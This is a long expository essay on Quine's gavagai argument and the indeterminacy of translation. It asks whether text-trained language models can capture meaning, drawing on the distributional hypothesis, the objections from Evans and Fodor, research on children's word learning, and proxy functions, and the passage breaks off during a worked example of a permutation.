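# Quine's Gavagai Argument as a Test of Whether Language Models Capture Meaning

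## The inference from shared contexts to shared meaning

The gavagai argument, a thought experiment in the philosophy of language that W. V. Quine published in 1960, concerns how much anyone can learn about what words mean by observing how people use them. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up because it bears on whether two words that occur in all the same contexts must mean the same thing. A language model that learns only from text has only contexts to learn from. If words with the same contexts can differ in meaning, there are differences in meaning that the model cannot learn. Even if they must mean the same thing, the model might still fail to capture what they mean.

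In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who must translate a wholly unknown language using only the speakers' observed behaviour and surroundings. He called this task radical translation. His example was the invented word "gavagai", which a speaker says when a rabbit is in sight. Quine argued that even everything the linguist could observe would not settle what the word refers to. He did not mean that people fail to understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that he judged communication by how smoothly conversation runs, and that he thought more than one translation could make it run smoothly.

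Writers on AI have used the example in different ways. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses Quine's argument to question whether ChatGPT's use of English is enough to show that its words mean what a friend's would. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) goes from "gavagai" to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of words emerges through their use, and says that the turn to statistical methods in computing has in a way proved Wittgenstein right.

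### How a text-trained model learns

A text-trained model is a statistical model of language whose training data are text alone. Most current ones learn by predicting the next word, in a procedure that Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sets out step by step. The model receives a stretch of text, w₁ to wᵢ, and gives each candidate for the next word a probability, P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ). At first it does no better than chance. After each prediction the training program compares the output with the word that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the error would shrink if the same passage came up again. Over a vast amount of text the predictions become good. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

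A chatbot then goes through further training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Engineers first train the model on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. So a finished chatbot has not learned from contexts alone, especially if its training included images. Millière and Buckner also warn that if a model learned by predicting words, it does not follow that it can do nothing else.

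Such a model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the word's distribution, meaning the textual contexts in which it occurs and how often it occurs in each. The simplest method is to count how often the word occurs near certain other words. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) gives a toy example in which "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing", so its vector is (50, 77, 3). The vector for "cat" is (48, 4, 2), and the vector for "bird" is (0, 10, 47).

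A common measure of the similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0, for words with no neighbours in common, to 1, for words whose neighbours occur in the same proportions. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

Since around 2013, researchers have mostly obtained vectors by prediction instead. Word2vec, an influential program from that year, trains a small neural network to guess a missing word from the words on either side. The network might have 10,000 input units, one per word, and a middle layer of 300 units. After training, the 300 connection weights from a word's input unit to the middle layer serve as its vector. Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors. *To the Limits of Distributional Semantics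 and Beyond* (Paperno 2022) illustrates this with a word2vec model in which "money" and "cash" have a cosine of 0.98, while "stock" and "phone" have a cosine of 0.04. Large language models also recompute each word's vector based on the surrounding text, so an ambiguous word gets different vectors in different sentences. Grindrod and colleagues argue that these models remain distributional at their core because they still start from a vector that captures a word's distribution across a large body of text.

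### What Harris claimed

These methods are based on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution. Its usual source is the American linguist Zellig Harris (1909–1992). In a 1951 passage that Paperno quotes, Harris presumed that any two morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of a language) with different meanings "also differ somewhere in distribution", meaning that some environments contain one and not the other. In 1954 he gave a graded version, which appears in Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics*. If A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, then "we will often find" that A and B also differ more in distribution.

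Harris's environments consist of other linguistic elements. The British linguist J. R. Firth, whose line about knowing a word "by the company it keeps" is usually quoted alongside Harris, had a broader notion of context, as Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?* The difference matters for Quine because his linguist observes the circumstances in which people speak. For text-trained models, the context is only the surrounding text.

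According to Lenci and Sahlgren, Harris never explicitly formulated the distributional hypothesis now attributed to him; he wanted a method for linguistics that did not begin from meanings, which is a more modest aim than a theory of what words stand for. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, reads him as treating linguistic meaning as differential, not referential. On that reading, distributions measure how far apart two words are but do not show what either of them names.

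### Four conditionals

Later authors state the hypothesis in opposite directions. Among the wordings that Sahlgren collects, one from 1965 runs from similar meanings to similar contexts and one from 2005 runs from the same contexts to similar meanings. The survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) also goes from contexts to meanings and cites Harris's paper of 1954, where the sentence goes from meanings to distributions. Clarke (2007), in *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language an Algebraic Framework*, words it as "if and only if", which asserts both directions at once. With "same" and "different" in place of "similar", there are four claims to keep apart:

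1. If two words differ in meaning, they differ in distribution.
2. If two words have the same distribution, they have the same meaning.
3. If two words differ in distribution, they differ in meaning.
4. If two words have the same meaning, they have the same distribution.

Claim 2 is the contrapositive of claim 1. A conditional "if A, then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", so anyone who accepts Harris's 1951 remark without exceptions must accept that the same distribution implies the same meaning. Claim 4 is likewise the contrapositive of claim 3. But claim 3 is the converse of claim 1, which swaps the two parts of the conditional, and a conditional can be true while its converse is false.

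Two words with different meanings and the same distribution would therefore refute only claims 1 and 2. Mickus, Constant and Paperno (2021), in *A Game Interface to Study Semantic Grounding in Text-Based Models*, looked for such pairs, reasoning that if they exist, text alone cannot connect words to the world. Two words with the same meaning and different distributions would refute only claims 3 and 4, and these are easy to find. "Sweat" and "perspire" occur in different contexts, and the German "Schnee" occurs among German words while "snow" occurs among English ones. Such pairs are a problem for an "if and only if" claim, but they do not threaten a model's ability to tell different meanings apart, which depends on claims 1 and 2.

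Suppose claims 1 and 2 hold without exception. Let d(w) be the distribution of a word w and m(w) its meaning. Claim 2 is then equivalent to the existence of a function f such that m(w) = f(d(w)) for every word in the language. The claim does not specify f or establish whether a model trained only on text could find it. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" differ in distribution, a model can in principle distinguish them, but this leaves open whether their distributions also determine which day each word names. Quine's linguist faces the same kind of problem, since he has one word, one body of evidence and several candidates for what the word refers to. Searching for pairs of words with identical distributions would not solve his problem, whatever the result.

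The graded versions need more caution. If words with similar meanings have similar contexts, it follows by contraposition only that words with dissimilar contexts have dissimilar meanings. Engineers rely on the converse, that words with similar contexts have similar meanings, which needs separate evidence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 word pairs are similar in meaning, and that 9 of those 10 have similar contexts. If another 91 pairs have similar contexts for some other reason, then only 9 of the 100 pairs with similar contexts are similar in meaning.

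Opposites supply one such reason, since "hot" and "cold" can usually describe the same things. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compared strongly contrasting pairs, synonyms and random pairs. Synonyms had more similar distributions than random pairs, as the hypothesis predicts, but contrasting pairs scored higher on average than synonyms. Scores also varied so much within each group that distributional similarity alone could not settle whether two words were synonyms or opposites. One can reply that "hot" and "cold" are close in meaning because both describe temperature, and Sahlgren defends a broad notion of similarity along these lines. This reply preserves the slogan but makes it less informative, because a model could then satisfy it while confusing hot with cold.

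Harris's own 1954 comparison comes closer to supporting an inference from distribution to meaning. Without the word "often", its contrapositive would be that if B is at least as close to A in distribution as C is, then B is at least as close to A in meaning. But a rule that often holds need not often hold once contraposed. The inference may fail for "hot", for example, because "cold" may well share more contexts with "hot" than "scalding" does, even though "cold" is further from "hot" in meaning.

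### Which meaning

The truth of all four conditionals depends on what "meaning" covers. In 1950 the linguist Martin Joos, whom Lenci and Sahlgren quote, defined the linguist's meaning of a morpheme as "the set of conditional probabilities of its occurrence" with all other morphemes. That definition makes the conditionals true automatically, so testing them requires a definition under which distribution could fail to match meaning.

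Three candidates for meaning recur in the debate. Referential meaning is the relation of words to the things they stand for, as "Monday" stands for a certain day. Inferential meaning is the relation of words to one another, shown in the inferences they support. For example, if today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday. Intended meaning is what a speaker wants to convey by an utterance on a particular occasion. Someone who answers an invitation to a late party with "It's Monday" probably wants to decline, although refusal is not part of the dictionary meaning of "Monday".

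Inferential meaning seems the easiest of the three to get from text, because text is full of people drawing conclusions. Millière and Buckner describe Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's 2022 argument that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they lack clear referents, so meaning must come largely from a concept's place among other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Millière and Buckner are not convinced that this settles the matter, because statistical correlations between words might only simulate inferential roles, and the philosopher Ned Block's original account of such roles also required links to perception and action.

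Researchers probably disagree partly because they have no agreed sense of "understand". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Two people could answer that question differently and still agree about everything such a model can do.

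### Missing evidence and missing facts

If the evidence leaves several candidate meanings open, the meaning may only be underdetermined, in which case one candidate may still be correct even though the evidence doesn't settle which. A detective whose clues fit two suspects is in this position, since one of them did commit the crime. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that no fact makes one of the rival translations the right one. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that on Quine's view there is nothing further to know, so the indeterminacy is not due to the linguist's limited powers.

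Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that translation is underdetermined only in the way every scientific theory is, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because rival translations remain even after one settles on a complete theory of nature, with all its physical facts. This reply depends on Quine's view that only facts about observable behaviour are relevant to meaning. Someone who also counts the history of a word, or what goes on in a speaker's head, can accept that translation is underdetermined but deny that it is indeterminate.

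If text only underdetermines meaning, there is a right answer about what a word means that a text-trained model may miss, and pictures or conversation might supply what it lacks. If meaning is indeterminate, there is no right answer for the model to miss. Quine accepted that this indeterminacy applies even to a speaker's own words. Critics such as John Searle found this unacceptable, since people surely know what they themselves mean. But anyone who uses the full indeterminacy thesis against ChatGPT has to accept that it applies to people too.

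A test of whether machines capture meaning is useful only if some speakers pass it and others fail, because a result that is the same for a person and a model cannot show what the person has and the model lacks. Mickus and colleagues used people as the benchmark in their study. If people could not tell two words apart from text either, that would show a limit of text as evidence for any reader. So for any version of the gavagai argument, one has to ask what evidence is available, which rival meanings that evidence leaves open, and whether the result separates machines from people. Eight cases allow this comparison: a linguist who hears "gavagai" beside a rabbit; a text that fits two interpretations; words that share almost all their contexts; an octopus that reads messages but never sees the islands they come from; recovering a speaker's meaning from text; matching languages, colours and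 images without a dictionary; the name "Peano", whose reference speakers inherit from one another; and the inner workings of the speaker.

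## A linguist hears "gavagai" beside a rabbit

In radical translation, the linguist has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to work from. But in *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) lets the linguist keep asking questions for as long as the speaker is willing to answer.

### From a first guess to a yes or no

A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" or "Lo, a rabbit" as a tentative translation. Waiting for more remarks would not help much. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer one remark at a time, so someone who sees a white rabbit and says the word for "Rabbit" does not say the other two, although they would agree with both. To discover such overlaps, the linguist has to ask the speaker about each sentence, such as "Gavagai?", in one scene after another.

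To do this, the linguist needs to recognise a yes and a no. Gestures are an unreliable guide, and Quine noted that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of those he was used to. Suppose the linguist's questions keep getting the answers "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's remarks back to them. People usually agree with what they have just said, so the word they regularly answer with is probably yes. The linguist can also respond to the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which one the speaker takes more calmly. Neither test is conclusive, but the linguist can drop the guess and make another if every later step runs into extraordinary difficulties.

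The linguist also has to know that the scene caused the answer. Quine imagined a sentence meaning roughly that someone is away tracking a giraffe. The speaker will agree to it all day, whatever is in view, so a yes beside a rabbit would not show that the sentence is about rabbits. The answer to "Gavagai?" changes from no to yes when a rabbit appears in an empty field.

### Stimulus meaning

Quine used this test to define the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, paired with those that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, together with whatever reaches the other senses. Quine referred to stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt assent, while a real rabbit in bad light might not.

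More exactly, a stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S if there is some other stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent when asked S after σ′, then assent when asked again after σ. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the full stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two sets. It belongs to one speaker at one time, and it depends on how long a stimulation may last. Some stimulations fall in neither set, such as a glimpse too poor for the speaker to decide.

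Stimulus meaning includes how the speaker would respond to scenes that will never occur, so the linguist can only sample it and generalise. But Quine granted the linguist knowledge of everything the speaker is disposed to say in any scene, so his argument does not depend on the sample being small.

Even the simple sentence "Gavagai" doesn't match "Rabbit" perfectly. Quine imagined a local rabbit-fly, with long wings and an erratic flight, which always stays near rabbits. The speaker sees the fly above a movement in the grass and says yes to "Gavagai", while the linguist, who doesn't know about the fly, would have said no. Quine thought that when the whole community knows about the fly, no experiment could separate how much of the speaker's yes is due to the meaning of the word and how much to that knowledge. The linguist therefore accepts an approximate match and attributes the remaining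 discrepancies to interference.

Sentences differ in how much they depend on such background knowledge. "Red" depends on it very little, "Rabbit" somewhat more, and "Bachelor" almost entirely, because whether someone says "Bachelor" on seeing a face depends on whom they know. Quine called a sentence an observation sentence to the degree that its stimulus meaning is the same for all speakers of the language. The linguist can translate these sentences first. The scenes that prompt a yes to the local equivalent of "Bachelor" would seem to have nothing in common. The linguist could still discover, without knowing what either sentence means, that any one speaker would always give the same answer to it as to the local equivalent of "Unmarried man".

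### The rabbit and its rivals

The linguist can quickly rule out many wrong translations of "Gavagai". If they first heard it beside a white rabbit, it might have meant "White", "Animal" or "White rabbit". Asking "Gavagai?" once beside a brown rabbit and once beside a white cat is enough to test all three. The table shows the answer to expect under each translation, assuming nothing else notable is in view.

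| If "Gavagai" means | White rabbit | Brown rabbit | White cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | yes | no | yes |
| Animal | yes | yes | yes |
| White rabbit | yes | no | no |
| Rabbit | yes | yes | no |
| Undetached rabbit part | yes | yes | no |
| Rabbit stage | yes | yes | no |
| Manifestation of rabbithood | yes | yes | no |

If the speaker answers yes, yes and no, the first three candidates are out. The last four remain, and adding more columns would not rule any of them out. An undetached rabbit part is an ear, a foot or any other portion of a rabbit still attached to it. Such parts are found exactly where there is a rabbit. (The word "undetached" is needed because a severed foot on a key ring is a rabbit part with no rabbit present.) A rabbit stage is a brief period of a rabbit's existence, such as the rabbit during one particular second. No one can see a rabbit without seeing one of its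 stages, or see a stage when there is no rabbit. Rabbithood is the property that all rabbits share, and it appears exactly where there is a rabbit. Quine added one more candidate, the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world, part of which is in view whenever a rabbit is.

Pointing does not help either, since a finger pointed at a rabbit also points at a part of it, a stage of it and a place where rabbithood is manifested. Saying that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it would not help either. Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again* that utterances causally connected to rabbits are typically also causally connected to rabbit stages and rabbit parts. This makes the gavagai argument harder to dismiss than arguments that "London" might refer to anything at all, including a distant star.

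The problem concerns the term "gavagai" rather than the whole sentence, which Quine wrote with a capital letter as "Gavagai". The sentence has roughly the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", and a linguist who says so is right or wrong about an objective matter. But the term might be true of rabbits, their parts or their stages. The two sentences can share a stimulus meaning even if the terms "gavagai" and "rabbit" are not true of the same things. This is the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that nothing settles which objects a speaker's terms refer to.

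### Pointing twice

An obvious test is to ask about sameness. The linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and asks, "Is this gavagai the same as that?" The ear and the foot are two parts of one rabbit, so if the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the rabbit. To test for stages, the linguist can point to the rabbit twice, a minute apart, and ask the same question.

But the linguist has to ask this in the speaker's language, and so must already have translated "is the same as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine's reply is that the expression might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The ear and the foot are parts of the same rabbit, so the speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant an undetached rabbit part. If the linguist pointed to the ears of two different rabbits, the speaker would say no on either translation. If "gavagai" meant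 a rabbit stage, the corresponding translation would be "is a stage of the same animal as". The linguist would have the same difficulty asking whether there is one gavagai here or two, because that requires knowing how the language counts.

No choice of places to point would help the linguist decide between the two translations. Let r(p) be the rabbit to which the part at place p belongs. When the linguist points to p and q, the question is whether the rabbit at p is the rabbit at q on the ordinary translation, and whether the parts at p and q belong to the same rabbit on the rival one. The answer to either question is yes exactly when r(p) = r(q), so the two questions have the same answer for every p and q.

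Expressions for sameness come into the linguist's possession through what Quine called analytical hypotheses. These are the linguist's guesses about how sentences divide into words and what each word or construction corresponds to in English. Before making them, the linguist can establish four things by questioning:

1. what the observation sentences mean, with the ordinary uncertainty of any generalisation from samples;
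2. which expressions work like "not", "and" and "or" between sentences;
3. which sentences speakers accept, or reject, whatever they are shown;
4. which pairs of sentences always get the same answer from the same speaker.

Point 2 is possible because speakers' assent and dissent reveal these expressions. An expression is a negation if it turns every short sentence a speaker accepts into one they reject, and vice versa. Speakers accept two short sentences joined by "and" exactly when they accept both. Quine found no such test for "all", "some", plural endings or "is the same as", because these depend on which objects the terms are true of, which the linguist is still trying to find out.

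Analytical hypotheses have to fit these four points, with some exceptions. If the simplest set implies that a whole community firmly believes all rabbits are reincarnated men, the linguist may accept that oddity when avoiding it would make the hypotheses much more complicated. Quine claimed that two sets could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He did not produce two such sets for any real language because, he explained, someone would have to translate the whole language a second time, from scratch and along different lines. He asked the reader to be persuaded by the nature of the data instead. His critics have mostly tried to show that the rival translations fail once the linguist moves from "Gavagai" to longer sentences.

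### White rabbits and rabbit ears

In 1975, the British philosopher Gareth Evans made the best-known attempt by combining "gavagai" with other predicates. Williams presents one of Evans's arguments as a choice among three bad options. Suppose "gavagai" is true of undetached rabbit parts. The linguist then has to say what the speaker's word for "white" is true of.

If the word for "white" is true of all and only white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot is a counterexample. The foot is a rabbit part and it is white, so the speaker should accept "white gavagai", but speakers reject it when they see a brown rabbit. If the word is true only of parts of white rabbits, it gives the right meaning for "white rabbit" but not for "white house". If it is true of the parts of any white thing, the brown rabbit is again a counterexample, because its white foot is itself a white thing, and each part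 of that foot is a rabbit part that belongs to a white thing.

Negation makes the mismatch easy to observe. The linguist has already identified "not" by the test of assent and dissent. Shown the brown rabbit, the speaker accepts "There is not a white gavagai here". If "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts and "white" applies to white things, the sentence is false, because the rabbit's white foot is visible. So a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" must also change the translation of something else.

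Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, gave a version without adjectives in 1993. Speakers have words for rabbits and for ears, and they deny that anything is both. But if both words are true of undetached parts, then both are true of a rabbit's ear, because it is a part of a rabbit and also a part of an ear. Williams notes that any set of things the linguist assigns to "ear" must include some rabbit parts, and Fodor's argument needs only that overlap.

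Christopher Hookway (1988) and Mark Richard (1997) defended Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that Evans and Fodor's strategy must fail because a translator can always adjust the translation of other terms until the overall translation fits again. The resulting translation may be complicated or unnatural, but it is not clear what would prevent the speaker from thinking that way.

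The adjustment for "white" shows what this involves. For a part x and a noun N, let w(x, N) be the whole N to which x belongs. If x is a rabbit's foot, w(x, rabbit) is the rabbit. The translator can then adopt three rules:

- "x is the same N as y" means that w(x, N) = w(y, N).
- "x is a white N" means that w(x, N) is white.
- "x is both an N and an M" means that w(x, N) = w(x, M).

The white foot of a brown rabbit no longer counts as a "white gavagai", because the rabbit is brown. A brick in a white house does count as a "white house". Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, because an ear is not identical to the rabbit it belongs to. The translator therefore avoids both objections, but "white" is no longer true of one fixed set of things, and what it contributes depends on the noun beside it.

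Fodor also considered a harder case, sentences of the form "A is an ear and A is a rabbit". The "and" joins two sentences, so Quine's own test fixes its meaning and the translator can't change it. If the name "A" stands for a piece of an ear, each half seems true by itself. The translator therefore has to tie the name to a noun, so that a name given to a rabbit is always read with the noun "rabbit". "A is an ear" then means that w(A, rabbit), the whole rabbit, is an ear, which is false. By this stage every rule refers to the whole rabbit, and a critic can fairly say that the speaker might as well be talking about it.

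This criticism appeals to simplicity, which Williams suggests Evans saw as a constraint that Quine had missed. On this view, a good account of a language should be simple, so it should treat predicates as true of things whose boundaries the speakers respond to. Quine agreed that linguists choose translations this way, but he took simplicity to be a reason for preferring one translation, not a discovery about the speaker. Whether one sides with Evans depends on whether one thinks the simplest account of someone's behaviour is therefore the true account of what they mean.

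Evans had a separate objection to rabbit stages, based on tense. "A rabbit was running" can be true even if the rabbit died while running. Suppose a translator takes "was running" to be true of any stage that comes after a running stage of the same animal. This rabbit has no later stage, so the sentence comes out false. Williams finds the replies to Evans convincing. The translator can apply the past tense to the whole sentence, so that it means that at some past time there was a running rabbit stage.

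To test the rival interpretations, Williams worked out explicit rules for a fragment of English on which "rabbit" is true of whole rabbits extended through time, of momentary stages, or of tiny parts. The rules covered tense, and he also considered counting. One rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many momentary stages, but anyone counting the rabbits there will say one. The translator can get this answer by counting two stages as one whenever they belong to the same animal. A harder case is "John read *War and Peace* yesterday", which is not true at any single instant of the day. Williams concluded that, to handle it, the stage account must also let some predicates hold relative to a stretch of time.

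Evans and Fodor do refute a cheap version of Quine's claim, on which the linguist could change one or two dictionary entries and leave the rest of the language alone. They have not shown that every rival fails, and Williams notes that Evans conceded as much at the end of his paper. Hookway and Richard make it plausible that a repair is always available, but this is still not a finished translation manual. Williams himself said that a full defence would need rules for natural language as a whole, and he did not believe that a formal proof of equivalence was possible for these rivals. (Proxy functions, which reassign objects to words one to one, avoid these repairs, since a rabbit has many parts but would have only one proxy.)

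### Dolan's missing evidence

*A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation* (Dolan, 1967), published in a journal for machine translation researchers, argues that Quine's list of evidence is incomplete and that Quine's own account presupposes this. John Dolan, then at the University of Chicago, did not dispute that the evidence on the list leaves the translation open.

The argument starts from sentences like "Bachelor", which the linguist could not translate by matching scenes. Quine proposed that the linguist learn the language as an infant would. Once bilingual, the linguist can consider which English sentence they would accept in exactly the same circumstances as the foreign one. Dolan pointed out that a single bilingual could not set the standard. Someone who caught a rabbit at the age of twelve might accept "Gavagai" in exactly the same scenes as "Lo, an animal of the sort I captured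 when I was twelve years old", and no one would call that a translation. So a good manual should pair a foreign sentence with an English one only if the two match for all bilinguals.

This standard works only if every foreign sentence whose acceptance depends on the scene has an English sentence that matches it for every bilingual. Dolan found this plausible but did not know whether it was true, and he asked what could explain it. People can become bilingual without help from other bilinguals. If they had only the evidence in Quine's four points, they could end up with different translations of "Bachelor", since Quine said that the four points do not allow anyone to translate it. If they still agree, something else must guide them.

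Dolan considered inborn dispositions to organise language in certain ways, but rejected them as an ad hoc explanation. He added that they would not help Quine, because if people's brains make them divide the world into rabbits and not rabbit stages, the linguist has no reason to hesitate between the two. He preferred the explanation that learners use evidence Quine left out. If so, the indeterminacy of translation does not follow from Quine's analysis, because the full evidence may settle what part of it leaves open.

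This is a good criticism of Quine's proof, but it does not show that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Dolan did not identify the missing evidence, so no one can check whether it would rule out rabbit parts. And the agreement he wanted to explain is about whole sentences. All bilinguals may well accept "Gavagai" just when they accept "Lo, a rabbit", but they would accept "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" in the same scenes, so their agreement does not settle what the term refers to.

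### Why children learn "rabbit" anyway

A child is in much the same position as Quine's linguist, but has no first language to translate into. Yet children learn around 60,000 words by age 18, according to a figure cited in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014). Psychologists often credit Quine with observing that a word heard in any scene has infinitely many possible meanings, and many have concluded that learning would be impossible unless something first narrowed the choice. Blythe and colleagues note that Quine never explicitly said there were infinitely many. They think he was worried that some wrong meanings fit exactly the same scenes as the right one.

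A bias towards whole objects may narrow the choice. A child who hears "rabbit" while a rabbit is in view assumes that the word names the animal, and not its ear, its fur or what it is doing. Blythe and colleagues trace the proposal to the psychologist John Macnamara in 1972. In a passage that Dolan quotes from an earlier book, Quine wrote that everyone is likely to see a rabbit "first and foremost as a unitary whole". In *Word and Object* he said that linguists rely on the same idea when they expect short words to stand for conspicuous wholes, and he had no objection as long as no one mistook this for a law of speech behaviour. Children may also work out what a new word means by attending to what the speaker is looking at, or by assuming that it does not mean the same as a word they already know.

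Such biases need not single out the right meaning at once, because a child hears most words many times. In "cross-situational learning", the learner compares the candidate meanings across these occasions. In the strictest form, the learner lists the meanings that come to mind on first hearing the word and strikes out any that don't come to mind on a later hearing. Blythe and colleagues asked whether this could work if there were infinitely many candidates. They assumed that the right meaning comes to mind every time the learner hears the word, and that each time, every wrong meaning has some chance, however small, of not coming to mind.

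Suppose also that the wrong meanings come to mind independently of one another and are numbered from most to least plausible. If the m-th has probability aₘ of coming to mind on one exposure, it survives t exposures with probability aₘᵗ. The expected number of surviving wrong meanings is the sum of aₘᵗ over all m. The learner can identify the word's meaning in finite time, with any desired probability below 1, if and only if this sum tends to zero as t grows.

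With finitely many candidate meanings, the sum always shrinks towards zero. With infinitely many, it depends on how quickly plausibility falls down the list. Blythe and colleagues tried a power law, aₘ = c·m^(−γ), where c is the probability of the most plausible wrong meaning and γ sets the rate of decline. The sum is then cᵗ times the sum of m^(−γt). The first factor shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the second is finite once t exceeds 1/γ, so the learner succeeds for any γ above zero.

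Their numerical example is deliberately unfavourable, with c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01. The most plausible wrong meaning comes to mind on 99 of every 100 exposures, and the others only slightly less often. In a simulation with about 16.8 million candidates, some 14 million would come to mind on an average exposure, and with infinitely many candidates the number would be infinite. But after 200 exposures, the expected number of wrong meanings left is only about 0.2. All but a fraction ε of learners get the word after roughly ln ε / ln c exposures, so 99% of them get it after about 460. The most plausible wrong meaning accounts for nearly all of this time, because the others have usually been ruled out by the time the slowest learners rule it out.

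A ranking is not always enough. If plausibility declines only with the logarithm of m, it still approaches zero, but so slowly that a learner with infinitely many candidates may never finish. This perhaps matters little in practice, because with c = 0.9 and a target of 99%, the problem would arise only with more than about 10¹⁸ candidates. Blythe and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the right meaning always comes to mind, and used a learner who keeps one favourite and replaces it when it fails to appear. In simulations with 100 meanings, this learner could succeed even when the right meaning came to mind on fewer than half of the exposures, as long as it did so more often than any other.

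These results concern what is possible in principle, since the researchers required only that learning take a finite time, not that it fit into a childhood. But the results do show that "no one could learn the word" doesn't follow from "infinitely many meanings fit the scene", because a fairly weak bias, applied repeatedly, can settle the word's meaning even when no single scene could.

Rabbit parts are a special case, though, because any scene that fits "rabbit" also fits "undetached rabbit part", so no scene can rule them out. Blythe and colleagues accept that a learner cannot eliminate a meaning that comes to mind every time the right one does, and their second assumption excludes such cases. So if the learner does eliminate "undetached rabbit part", they do so through bias alone, by thinking only of the rabbit on some occasion when its attached parts were also present.

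The researchers also suggest that strange meanings may be harmless because learners never think of one without also thinking of a more plausible meaning. For example, whoever thinks of rabbit parts also thinks of rabbits. This argument works when the word being learned is "horse", because once the learner has ruled out "rabbit", rabbit parts must have been ruled out too. It doesn't work when the word is "rabbit", because the more plausible meaning is the correct one and the learner never rules it out.

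A child might be born among people who do mean undetached rabbit parts by "gavagai" and who use "same" and "white" in ways adjusted to fit. With the usual bias towards whole objects, the child takes the word to mean "rabbit". The child will still say "gavagai" when the adults do, count gavagais as they do, and agree that the ear and the foot are the same gavagai, so no one will ever correct the child. By every outward sign the child will have learned the word, despite having, by hypothesis, got its reference wrong. Quine would reject the hypothesis because he denied that there is any fact about reference for the child to get wrong, and his dispute with Chomsky was over that denial.

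Children's success shows that people with similar biases come to use words alike. Quine never doubted this, so their success does not refute him. Children learn words even though their evidence also fits rival meanings such as "undetached rabbit part," so his argument does not show that a learner who relies on biases must fail. If a machine fails to learn a word that children learn, one would have to look for the cause in its evidence or its biases rather than in the existence of rival meanings.

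## One text with two interpretations

A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" must then adjust "white", "ear" and many other words one at a time, and critics can object to each adjustment. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) and later work, Quine adjusted all the words together using a proxy function, a one-to-one reassignment of objects to words that leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged.

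*Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) describes the method in two steps. The interpreter first picks a rule that gives every object a proxy, with no two objects sharing one. The rule might pair each physical object with its "cosmic complement", which is the rest of the physical universe. The interpreter then reassigns the words so that each name refers to the proxy of whatever it referred to before, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it was true of before. "George W. Bush" now refers to the whole universe apart from George W. Bush, but "George W. Bush was a president" is still true, because "was a president" is now true of the complements of presidents.

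Nimtz thinks Quine almost entirely abandoned his original argument in favour of the proxy-function argument because the objections to interpreting "gavagai" as "rabbit part" do not apply to proxy functions.

### A language with three names

In a small enough language, one can check every simple sentence. Suppose its speakers talk only about a rabbit, a fox and an owl. The fox and the owl are hungry. The fox watches the rabbit, and the owl watches the fox. The language has three names, the predicate "is hungry" and the relation "watches". Interpretation I is the ordinary one. Interpretation J comes from a permutation, a proxy function that only rearranges the existing objects. The fox is the rabbit's proxy, the owl is the fox's, and the rabbit is the owl's.

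| Expression | Interpretation I | Interpretation J |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | the rabbit | the fox |
| "Bruno" | the fox | the owl |
| "Clem" | the owl | the rabbit |
| "is hungry" | true of the fox and the owl | true of the owl and the rabbit |
| "watches" | fox to rabbit, owl to fox | owl to fox, rabbit to owl |

Three sentences contain "is hungry" and nine contain "watches", counting those like "Ada watches Ada". On I, four of the twelve are true: "Bruno is hungry", "Clem is hungry", "Bruno watches Ada" and "Clem watches Bruno". On J, "is hungry" is true of the owl and the rabbit, which are now named "Bruno" and "Clem". "Watches" now relates the owl to the fox (Bruno to Ada) and the rabbit to the owl (Clem to Bruno). So the same four sentences are true and the other eight are false.

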